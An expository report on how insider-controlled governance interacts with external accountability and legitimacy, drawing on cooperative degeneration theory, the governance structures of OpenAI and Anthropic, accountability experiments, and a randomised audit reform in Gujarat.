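# Insular governance and external accountability in organisations that control safety-critical technology

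## What insular governance and external accountability mean

Governance is insular when insiders choose an organisation's main decision-makers, supply most of the information those decision-makers rely on, and hold most of the power to remove them. The insiders may be staff, founders, or trustees who pick their own successors. External accountability is a duty to explain decisions to outsiders who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. How the two interact matters most where an organisation controls safety-critical technology, whose failure can kill people or cause other severe harm, including to people who never chose to use it. Nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft are long-established examples. Some developers of advanced AI describe their products in similar terms, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted unusual forms of governance for that reason.

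An outside stakeholder is anyone the organisation affects who neither works for it nor governs it. This includes customers, regulators, governments, the general public and investors. An ordinary company answers to its shareholders far more strictly than to other outsiders. A founder who shuts shareholders out of decisions therefore makes the company more insular, even though the founder may be doing so for the public's benefit.

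### Accountability

People often use the word "accountability" as little more than a compliment. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, called it "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that researchers could check cases against. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or organisation, and a forum that receives the actor's account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or sometimes a journalist. The relationship counts as accountability only if the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

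Transparency, consultation and control can each pass for accountability, but none meets this test on its own. Publishing information does not put it before anyone in particular who will scrutinise it. Consultation feeds views into a decision beforehand, while an account comes afterwards. Control is a broader category that includes direct orders and financial incentives, which steer conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. A company that posts a safety report on its website is therefore transparent, but it has given an account only if an identifiable body can question the report and the answers may have consequences.

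Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, rather than its actual use, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines and prison but also a ruined reputation or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. Even a voluntary audit can count, because an organisation can place itself under an obligation, although a private company may be able to drop an obligation it chose to take on.

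Bovens was writing about European public bodies, for which he lists five types of forum:

- political (voters, elected representatives, parties, the media)
- legal (courts)
- administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen)
- professional (peers and disciplinary tribunals)
- social (interest groups, clients, the public at large)

For a private company, the list should also include shareholders, whom he had no reason to cover. The social forum is the one that matters to people living near a reactor or under a flight path, but he trusts it least. Such groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences, and he treats whether they amount to full accountability as an empirical question.

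Two difficulties that he describes also apply to companies. The first is "many eyes". Forums apply different standards, so an organisation may satisfy one and fail another, and the number of forums is a poor measure of how accountable it is. The second is "many hands", which means that outsiders often cannot work out who inside an organisation contributed what to a decision. Courts can get round this by holding the organisation itself liable, and parliaments by blaming whoever is at the top. Neither approach works well if the organisation chart does not show who holds the real power. This can happen under staff-led governance, where founders or employees have the decisive say, either by legal right or because the firm cannot run without them.

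Insular governance does not exclude external accountability by definition. If only insiders can remove the leaders, outsiders lose one important consequence they could impose, but courts can still award damages, regulators can still withdraw a licence, and customers can still leave. Whether those consequences remain effective when outsiders have no say over who leads is an empirical question.

### Legitimacy

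Legitimacy is outsiders' acceptance that an organisation is entitled to the power it holds. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds by what the acceptance rests on. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, passengers accept an airline because it gets them where they want to go. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the organisation does, judged by some norm. Cognitive legitimacy rests on the organisation being comprehensible and taken for granted. Reinecke et al., in *Moral multiplexity*, describe cognitive legitimacy in terms of the subconscious assumptions by which people sort an organisation into a class they already know. A company with a novel governing body cannot count on cognitive legitimacy, at least at first.

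*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, distinguishes four states. An organisation is "accepted" when people take it for granted, "proper" when someone has recently examined it and approved, "debated" when stakeholders actively disagree about it, and "illegitimate" when the prevailing judgement is that it should reform radically or close. Most organisations are accepted. Nobody has examined them recently, and according to the review this makes their position more secure than recent approval would.

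Legitimacy and accountability can therefore move in opposite directions. Deephouse and colleagues cite early institutional theorists who thought a main benefit of legitimacy was that it protected an organisation from questions. An organisation that everybody trusts may face very little scrutiny, so public confidence in it is weak evidence that anyone is holding it to account.

### Five organisational forms

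Insular organisations can take several legal forms, which differ in who votes, who gets the money and who can dismiss the people in charge. The table gives the typical arrangement for each form, though individual charters vary.

| Form | Who votes for the board | Who receives the profit | Who can remove the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative | Worker-members, one vote each, for at least a majority of seats | Worker-members, after reserves and reinvestment | Worker-members, through the board they elect |
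| Employee-owned firm | Often a trustee who holds shares for the staff | Staff, as bonuses or as the value of their shares | The trustee, or the staff where the rules give them a vote |
| Foundation-owned firm | The foundation's board, which commonly picks its own successors | The foundation, for its stated purpose, and any minority investors | The foundation's board |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter provides otherwise | Shareholders | Shareholders, through the board they elect |
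| Founder-controlled company | Shareholders, with the founders holding most of the votes | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares | In practice, the founders themselves |

The worker cooperative is the most openly inward-facing form. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity* describes elected representatives as "accountable to the membership", and the Alliance's *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), a June discussion draft, would extend that duty to everyone in a senior leadership role. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with a real forum and real consequences, but the forum is inside the firm. The money mostly stays inside too. Singapore's Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, in *Principles governing co-ops*, lists development of the cooperative, reserves and benefits to members among the uses of a surplus. The *World Declaration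 on Worker Cooperatives* from CICOPA, the international body for worker cooperatives, includes community and local development among its aims, alongside jobs and wealth for worker-members, but outsiders have no vote. An airline's passengers would have no vote in an investor-owned company either, so the relevant comparison is between worker-members and investors.

Owning a firm is different from governing it. The commentary in *Worker Cooperative Definition 2015* notes that workers can hold a controlling interest without any right to elect the board, so it requires that they elect a majority of the board on the basis of one worker, one vote. Many employee-owned firms would fail that requirement because a trustee does the voting, although the staff receive the gains.

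The foundation at the top of a foundation-owned firm has no owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that in the United States a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, its directors owe their duties to its purposes, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The attorney general is therefore typically the only outsider who can sue, and has many other responsibilities.

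A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is defined by its directors' duty rather than by who controls it. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. This duty does not change who elects them. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has acknowledged that the form permits directors to weigh the public's interests without making them directly accountable to the public. It gave this as its reason for adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with power to elect a majority of its board. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, affected outsiders gain no right to sue, and courts defer heavily to whatever balance the directors strike.

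Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, in which one class carries many more votes than the other. A public benefit corporation can also be founder-controlled, in which case one person decides what its legal duty to the public requires.

### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is a causal chain that begins with insiders choosing the decision-makers. Because outsiders play no part in that choice, they receive less information, and their disapproval has fewer consequences for the decision-makers. Over time, decisions come to follow the insiders' interests and beliefs where these differ from what outsiders need. Outsiders eventually notice this, and the organisation's legitimacy falls.

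Each step can fail. A strict regulator may force a closed board to disclose information and face penalties it would otherwise escape. Decision-makers may also adjust their conduct in advance because they expect someone to judge it unfavourably, as Bovens observes many do. Decisions may stay close to outsiders' interests because insiders share them, as a pilot shares the passengers' interest in landing safely. Even if decisions diverge from those interests, outsiders may go on taking the organisation for granted for years. Causation could also run the other way, since an organisation that has lost public trust has a motive to close itself off. Falling legitimacy in an insular organisation is therefore consistent with the claim but does not establish it.

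The rival claim is that outside pressure causes the drift and insulation prevents it. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales developed the best-known version, which they call "amoral drift", for companies with widely scattered shareholders. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises it, shareholders care about social harm only as far as they feel responsible for it. Suppose a bidder offers a premium of $10 a share and plans to raise profits by scrapping a safety programme. A shareholder may value the programme at far more than $10, but her few votes will not decide the outcome, so refusing would lose her the premium without saving the programme. She sells, and so do the others. The board anticipates this and scraps the programme first to avoid the takeover. Directors who believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value will do the same even without a bidder.

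Hart and Zingales suggest three options for a founder who wants to keep a company "clean": protective clauses in the charter, dual-class shares, or an entrenched board like those of charitable foundations. Each makes governance more insular because it takes power from the ordinary shareholders and gives it to the board or a controlling owner.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a different argument when it announced its trust in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public cannot bargain over an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve those people. Anthropic was defending its own structure, though the reasoning does not depend on who offers it.

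The rival claim can also be applied to pressure from a government rather than a bidder. Officials who control contracts or licences may press an organisation to move faster or to drop a restriction, and leaders they cannot replace can refuse more easily. Hart and Zingales's model does not cover this case because it deals only with shareholders.

The main objection to the rival claim is that shareholders are not the only source of pressure for profit. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies guarded against shareholders while giving large stakes in future profits to the employees and technology suppliers they depended on. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push for profit just as investors would. If that is right, a board that is well insulated from the stock market can still face pressure for profit from its own staff.

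The claim and its rival can both be true, since they mostly concern different outsiders. In an ordinary company, investors want returns and can remove directors, while the people who bear the risk of an accident want safety but have no such power. Insulation from investors helps the people at risk only if insiders use their freedom on those people's behalf, or if someone else can make them do so. Much of the disagreement is about how often either condition holds.

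### Leaving the mission and losing consent

Critics of an organisation often confuse two failures. Suppose a company is founded to generate nuclear power cheaply and safely. If it cuts maintenance to raise its dividend, that is mission drift, a gradual gap between stated purpose and conduct. If it runs the reactor as promised but the surrounding towns no longer want a reactor there, it has kept to its mission but lost the consent of outsiders.

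In 1984, Paul Hirsch and John Andrews drew a closely related distinction, which Deephouse and colleagues adopt. A performance challenge is an accusation that an organisation is failing at the purpose for which it claims support. A value challenge is an objection to the purpose itself, however well the organisation serves it. These challenges correspond only loosely to the two failures, because an organisation can also fail at its purpose through incompetence. But the remedies differ in the same way. An organisation can answer a performance challenge by showing that it is competent, but this does not help with a value challenge, where people want reassurance about its character and social responsibility.

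The distinction between drift and consent affects how to read almost any evidence on insular governance. Mission guardians (self-appointed trustees or directors who can put a firm's mission ahead of its investors' interests) exist to prevent drift. They may do this well but do nothing to secure consent. They may even make consent harder to win, since people who are certain of a purpose have little reason to ask whether others share it. A study showing that foundation ownership preserves a firm's purpose would support the rival claim about drift but leave the question of consent open.

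### Why an arrangement that worked can stop working

People can also start to question an insular arrangement that has not changed. Deephouse and colleagues describe legitimacy as a continuing process in which the organisation, the people judging it and the standards they apply all change. Most judgements stay passive until an event prompts people to reconsider. For a food company, that event could be a listeria outbreak or a move into a new field such as genetically modified crops. People then assess the organisation deliberately, and it has to justify arrangements that nobody had noticed before.

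Growth has this effect because it increases the number of people affected who never joined or dealt with the organisation. Ten engineers who answer only to one another become a public concern when their product grows from a prototype into a system that a country's hospitals run on. New funders expect a return and may be able to withhold the next round of funding, whatever their voting rights under the charter. When a product becomes more dangerous, errors do more harm and affect people who had no part in the decision, so the informal trust that suited the earlier risk is no longer enough.

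Anthropic planned for its trust to gain board seats in stages, on the hypothesis that a young company works best with streamlined governance and few parties to satisfy, and that checks and balances become more critical as its effects on society deepen. The hypothesis is plausible, but the checks are due to take effect just as the company becomes more valuable, when investors and staff who hold shares have the most to lose from them.

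## Theories of how inward-facing organisations drift

Researchers developed most theories of organisational drift by studying political parties, trade unions and worker cooperatives. None of these handled dangerous technology. The theories mainly concern what insiders do to one another, such as leaders gathering power at the members' expense or members shutting out newcomers. Showing that drift also harms outsiders requires a separate argument.

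### Oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels argued around 1910 that small groups of permanent officials end up running even the parties and unions most committed to democracy. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". *La question de la dégénérescence dans les coopératives de production* (Maroudas and Rizopoulos, 2014) reconstructs his argument from two premises: a democratic organisation that grows larger and more complex needs the same people to stay in its senior posts for long periods, and its members differ widely in skill. The people in post therefore build up knowledge that other members lack, which gives them wide discretion over decisions even if they are not greedy.

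In 1974 Albert Meister extended the idea to cooperatives, all of which he thought would pass through four stages. The first is enthusiasm. In the second, the need to survive pushes the cooperative towards conventional management. In the third, members give up their original ideals and delegate more decisions, and in the fourth, the administrators are in charge. Members grow apathetic as managers gain control of information, and the managers eventually shift the cooperative's goals towards their own interests.

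The best reply is Elster's (1989) argument that members can keep ultimate control while handing current authority to others. For instance, the members of a cooperative can choose the selection criteria for layoffs, then authorise a manager to decide when to lay people off and how many. He adds that identifying an expert takes far less expertise than being one.

This answers Michels's first premise better than his second. Members who delegate still need to know whether the manager has followed their instructions, and the manager may be their only source of that information. The difficulty is greater in safety-critical work. A lay board can probably hire a competent reactor engineer, but it will struggle to tell whether her estimate of accident risk is too low by a factor of ten.

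Maroudas and Rizopoulos accept that the pressures in both accounts are real, but dispute that drift is inevitable. They also point out that members of a producer cooperative cannot trade their shares on a stock market, so its managers do not face the threat of takeover, which is one of the outside pressures on managers of a listed company.

### Degeneration

The social reformer Beatrice Webb and the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg both argued that worker cooperatives would either fail or turn into ordinary capitalist firms, a claim known as the degeneration thesis. *Worker Cooperatives for a Democratic Economy* (Harris and Jervis, 2024) describes three forms of degeneration. Degeneration is constitutional when the cooperative excludes employees from membership, organisational when decision-making becomes centralised, and cultural when the pursuit of profit displaces the original ethos.

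One explanation for drift is that cooperatives are less efficient than their competitors and have to copy them to survive. They may be too small for economies of scale, or have trouble raising money because they lack collateral. The economist Avner Ben-Ner identified a different cause that can affect even successful cooperatives.

Suppose 100 members share $10m a year, or $100,000 each. Twenty of them retire, and the cooperative replaces them with employees on $60,000. If the employees are as productive as the people they replaced, the total is still $10m. Wages take $1.2m of it, and the remaining 80 members share $8.8m, or $110,000 each. They have each gained $10,000 a year by not admitting anyone. The incentive also grows as the membership shrinks:

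| Members | Employees on $60,000 | Income per member |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 80 | 20 | $110,000 |
| 60 | 40 | $126,667 |
| 40 | 60 | $160,000 |
| 20 | 80 | $260,000 |

No member loses at any stage, because those who leave were retiring anyway. The people who would otherwise have become members do lose, but they have no vote. *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms*, a study of French producer cooperatives, therefore treats a rising proportion of non-member workers as the sign of degeneration.

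The calculation assumes that members earn more than the going wage and that employees are as productive as members. In a struggling cooperative where a member's share has fallen to $60,000, hiring employees gains the other members nothing. The gain would also disappear if the 20 employees worked less hard because they had no stake, and output fell by $800,000, or 8%.

If retiring members could sell their places, they would have a reason to insist on successors, because newcomers would pay for the right to a higher income. But Ben-Ner (1984), in *On the stability of the cooperative type of organization*, concluded that even competitive markets for membership are not generally enough to stop cooperatives from becoming capitalist firms. Hiring employees also has a non-financial attraction, as Harris and Jervis note, because it lets a cooperative grow without diluting its founders' control.

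Chris Cornforth of the Open University denied that this drift was inevitable. The Socialist Entrepreneur's *Degeneration and Regeneration in Worker Cooperatives* (2019) summarises his case studies of four small and medium-sized cooperatives in the mid-1980s. All four had started in the 1970s as small groups that took decisions directly, and three were coping with growth without giving up their democratic principles. Cornforth suggested that a cooperative with more than 15 to 20 members needs some elected representatives alongside direct votes. He also favoured rotating people between jobs so that expertise was not limited to a few members. He worried less about formal managers than about informal elites, because members cannot hold people to account for a management role that nobody acknowledges.

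Three successes refute a claim that all cooperatives degenerate quickly. They are weak evidence of how common degeneration is, or of what happens after 30 years or with 1,000 members, and Cornforth limited his own conclusion to the short term. Harris and Jervis find no consensus in the wider literature. Some of the later studies they review describe a cycle in which cooperatives lose some of their democracy and then recover it through reform, which suggests that cooperatives tend to degenerate but that their members can resist it.

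Degeneration may not be the main concern for people outside the firm. A cooperative can keep every worker as a member and give each an equal vote, and still pollute a river if its members prefer higher incomes to cleaner water.

### Selection and the departure of dissenters

Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, proposed in 1987 that an organisation's staff become more alike over time through three ordinary processes. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Nobody has to punish dissent for this to happen, because potential dissenters have either left or never applied. The organisation may then be slow to notice that the world around it has changed.

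The argument is weakest in assuming that people who share values will also share judgements. Doctors at a hospital that hires only people who care about patients can still argue fiercely about treatment. People who leave an organisation can also inform outsiders, if they are free to talk.

Degeneration theorists worry about the opposite danger, that newcomers will not share the founders' values. Cornforth's remedy was a strong common ideology, maintained through recruitment, induction and training. Maroudas and Rizopoulos also rely on ideology, loyalty and trust, and describe the cooperative as a kind of "missionary organisation". If Schneider is right, hiring for commitment to the mission may prevent mission drift but make it less likely that anyone inside will question how the organisation pursues that mission. Job rotation avoids much of this problem because it spreads knowledge without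 requiring people to agree.

### Formal commitments and daily practice

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. A hospital, a school or a company gains legitimacy from having the right committees and policies. Where these get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps them separate from that work and avoids inspecting closely what its staff do. The argument depends on outsiders rewarding the appearance of a commitment and being unable to check easily whether anyone acts on it.

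Executive pay may be one example. Many companies link bonuses to environmental and social targets, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett which found that companies set these targets at levels executives nearly always reach. Gad Weiss, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute, suggests that the governance structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may similarly work better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing it.

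However, a commitment made for show can become binding later if an outsider can enforce it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to reduce the nonprofit to a minority shareholder in its business. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), it abandoned that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed. Whatever OpenAI's founders intended in 2015, their choice of a nonprofit gave two public officials influence over the restructuring ten years later. Meyer and Rowan's mechanism is therefore most likely to operate where no outsider can enforce the commitment.

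### How harm to outsiders can follow

None of these mechanisms explains why insiders would approve something that endangers other people. There are at least two possible reasons, and a simplified case shows the difference between them.

Suppose a company's 5,000 insiders would share $100m, or $20,000 each, if it released a new product. The release carries a 1% chance of causing $50bn of harm, spread evenly over a population of 300m that includes the insiders. The expected harm is $500m, or about $1.67 a person. Insiders who think only of themselves will therefore approve the release, although it has an expected net cost to society of $400m.

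Insiders could refuse the release without being especially generous. If they counted each dollar an outsider lost as 20 cents of their own, the expected harm would count as a $100m loss to them, exactly cancelling their gain. If they gave outsiders' losses any more weight than that, they would refuse.

Now suppose the insiders count everyone's losses equally but all mistakenly believe the chance of disaster is 0.1%. They calculate an expected harm of $50m against a gain of $100m, and approve the release because they think it will leave society $50m better off. The actual expected result is still a net loss to society of $400m.

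In general, insiders refuse only if the weight they give to outsiders, multiplied by the probability they assign to the harm, exceeds 0.2% (the $100m gain divided by the $50bn harm). Two moderate faults can therefore together cause a bad decision that neither would cause alone. Insiders who give outsiders a weight of 0.3 but know the true risk is 1% will refuse, because the product is 0.3%. Insiders who give outsiders full weight but think the risk is 0.5% will also refuse. Insiders with both faults get a product of 0.15% and go ahead.

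Weiss draws much the same distinction between a "conflict problem", in which decision-makers put other considerations ahead of safety, and a "competence problem", in which they fail to recognise the danger. The two problems need different remedies. If the law made the company pay for all the harm it caused, and it could afford to, selfish insiders would refuse to proceed because they would expect a bill of $500m, but mistaken insiders would carry on because they would expect a bill of only $50m. To stop the mistaken insiders, someone with an independent estimate of the risk has to be able to challenge theirs.

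Weiss adds that independent guardians, even if they have fewer conflicts of interest, may be less competent than the entrepreneurs they oversee because they know less about the product. In this example, altruistic trustees who rely on the company's own risk estimate would approve the release, just as the altruistic insiders did.

Shareholders who stood to collect the $100m would be as tempted as the staff, so the selfish version of the case applies to any company and does not count specifically against insular governance. The mistaken version may count against it. If 5,000 people estimated the risk independently, some would probably put it above 0.2% and object. Schneider's theory suggests that in an inward-facing organisation those people are more likely to have left or never joined, and outsiders who might have objected in their place have no standing to do so.

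Outsiders can also be wrong. A regulator who believed the risk was 10% when it was really 0.1% would block a release worth $50m to society. The example also ignores any benefit to customers, which would raise the cost of excessive caution.

### Drift towards profit

The two main legal arguments about mission guardians at AI companies start from different parts of this problem. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on a conflict of interest, the pressure for profit from "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits.

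The argument begins with equity, which start-ups offer employees because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. A salaried employee ordinarily has reason to be cautious, because she may lose her job if a risky strategy fails and gains little if it succeeds. Equity gives her a share of the success. AI developers also have less to fear from failure than most employees, since they can easily find work elsewhere.

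These stakeholders also have more leverage than ordinary shareholders. A company can keep operating when a shareholder sells, but not if its researchers walk out or its supplier of computing power withdraws. The chapter quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

The chapter discusses paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, but such awards typically run for three years and some dangers may take decades to appear. It also discusses raising money through debt that converts into equity if the founders abandon the mission, which would make abandoning it expensive for existing shareholders. A start-up could then pay staff in cash if enough investors were willing to buy the debt, which the chapter describes as doubtful. It concludes that the public should not rely on private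 arrangements to control serious risks.

Large stakes can also make staff more careful, which is a reason to doubt part of this argument. Suppose the disaster in the release example would also wipe out the company. A 1% chance of losing shares worth $10bn has an expected cost of $100m, the same as the gain from the release. If the 5,000 insiders together held more than $10bn of equity, an average of more than $2m each, self-interest alone would lead them to refuse the release. Similarly, Weiss thinks that limiting investors' profits would weaken their reason to support safety measures that protect the company's long-term value.

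This protection works only if people can trace the disaster to the company, and if the disaster happens before the staff have sold their shares. It also depends on insiders judging the risk accurately. Insiders who believed that the chance of disaster was 0.1% would need to hold $100bn before the possible loss deterred them. The superstakeholder argument is therefore strongest for harms that are delayed, hard to attribute or too small to threaten the company's survival.

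There is little direct evidence. The chapter's main case is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed Altman. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what drove events. Employees would have made the same threat whether they feared for the value of their shares, trusted Altman or thought the board had made a mistake. A better test would compare staff with large and small stakes in the same company, or companies that pay in equity with similar ones that pay in cash.

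### Guardians who answer to nobody

In a paper published in May 2026, Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, accept that guardians may do too little to resist pressure for profit, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it. If investors also cannot replace the guardians, nobody can correct their errors of judgement. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals", meaning that they act on behalf of others but nobody can instruct or dismiss them.

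Guardians can cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and also setting back their own mission. Fried and Reiter find this at both of the companies they identify as having given guardians full protection from investors. At Ben & Jerry's, directors tried to stop sales of its ice cream in Israel but ended up with an arrangement that made those sales permanent. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, he returned, and several safety-minded researchers later left.

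Foundations control many profitable companies without such conflicts, but Fried and Reiter consider most of these a poor comparison for OpenAI. The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, needs the company's profits to fund a school, and the foundation behind Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, relies on dividends to support medical research. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require it to give up a profitable product.

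Guardians can fail through weakness, but the paper usefully adds that they can also overestimate a danger as easily as insiders can underestimate it, or pursue a cause of their own. Its evidence comes from only two companies, however, and Ben & Jerry's had gone about 20 years without an open conflict before the dispute began. Weiss declined to draw general conclusions from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too small a sample, and the same caution applies here. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

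It is also unclear whether the guardians failed because they had too much power. Unilever, the parent company, overruled them at Ben & Jerry's, and staff and investors overruled them at OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* interprets the OpenAI episode as showing that the board was too weak to resist superstakeholders, while Fried and Reiter interpret it as showing that the board overreached. The facts fit both accounts, and choosing between them would require knowing what would have happened if the board had prevailed or had never acted.

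Fried and Reiter also use "accountability" more narrowly than this report does, to mean investors' power to replace the guardians. Investors can't replace OpenAI's guardians, but the attorneys general can intervene if the guardians neglect the mission, so the guardians do answer to someone outside the company. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this check but doubt that the officials will have the will, means or political influence to use it well. They also leave open whether society is better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI, since their aim is to point out a neglected drawback.

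Their preferred safeguard is to let a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's structure allows. This would help if guardians were blocking a valuable product for no good reason. It would do much less to protect people from a dangerous product, because the investors would share in the $100m and have little reason to dismiss guardians who approved the release. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies the same gap in the right of some Anthropic stockholders to sue the company's trustees. Stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

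## Experiments on scrutiny, auditors and like-minded groups

An experiment can change one link in the causal chain while holding the others constant, which a case history cannot do. Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they expect to have to explain their judgements, and economists have tested whether auditors report differently when the audited company no longer chooses and pays them. These experiments last from an hour to two years, so they cannot show how an organisation gradually changes over decades.

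### Justifying a decision to an audience

In a typical experiment on accountability, researchers ask people to make a judgement and tell some of them that they will have to justify it to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that expecting to justify a judgement can reduce errors, make no difference or make the errors worse. It helps mainly when people do not know their audience's views, believe the audience is well informed, and learn that they will have to justify their judgement before they form it.

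Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, tested three predictions that help to explain this pattern:

- People who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, will shift towards the audience's view because this takes the least effort.
- People who do not know what the audience thinks will consider the question from several sides and criticise their own reasoning in advance.
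- People who have already committed themselves will spend most of their effort defending their position.

The results supported all three predictions, although individuals differed in how they coped.

An engineer who knows that most of her colleagues want to release a product can easily tell them it is ready, but she will have to explain any doubts at length. If she expected questions from a competent stranger, she would have to prepare for objections to either answer. A company can therefore hold many internal reviews and still gain little from them.

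An outside audience can be just as predictable. A manager who knows that an inspector always prefers delay may simply recommend delay. Insiders can also make their audience less predictable, for example by bringing in a reviewer from an unrelated division. These experiments are therefore evidence against insular governance only where insiders know one another's opinions better than they know outsiders' opinions. That is likely in a small organisation that recruits people for their commitment to its mission.

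The timing of the demand also matters. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, describes a study, based on a murder trial, in which accountability helped only if participants heard about it before they saw the evidence. Accountability in Bovens's sense can meet this condition even though the account comes after the decision, because a decision-maker can know in advance that an account will be due. A company that learns about an inquiry only after an accident is more likely to defend what it did.

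Most of this research uses short tasks with small stakes, and participants rarely have to work with their audience afterwards. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but they could also increase the pressure to agree with whoever controls promotions. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, came closer to working life by asking staff from several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Although the meeting was simulated, the result suggests that professional experience does not remove the pressure to agree.

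An audience can judge either how someone reached a decision or how the decision turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments that favour judging the process, but they also identify blind spots in that research. When disasters are rare, outsiders have reason to look at the process because they will usually learn nothing from the outcome about whether the decision-makers were careful. If a release carries a 1% chance of disaster, the people who approve it will appear to have been right 99 times out of 100. However, judging the process can encourage the kind of display that Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organisation completes every form and leaves its daily work unchanged.

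### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the ordinary system, each plant hires and pays an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The auditor then sends a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

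The rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

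Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different audit system over two years, as reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for reformed audits and left the others under the ordinary system.

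| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool of research funds |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | One late round, unknown to the auditors | 20% of readings, throughout |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

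Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this type, so they did not compete for the work. The staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors under the reformed system received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

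The late round of checks at the ordinary plants showed how poor the existing reports were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. They seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

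The reforms reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution themselves, including at plants that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because a few plants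 under the ordinary system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

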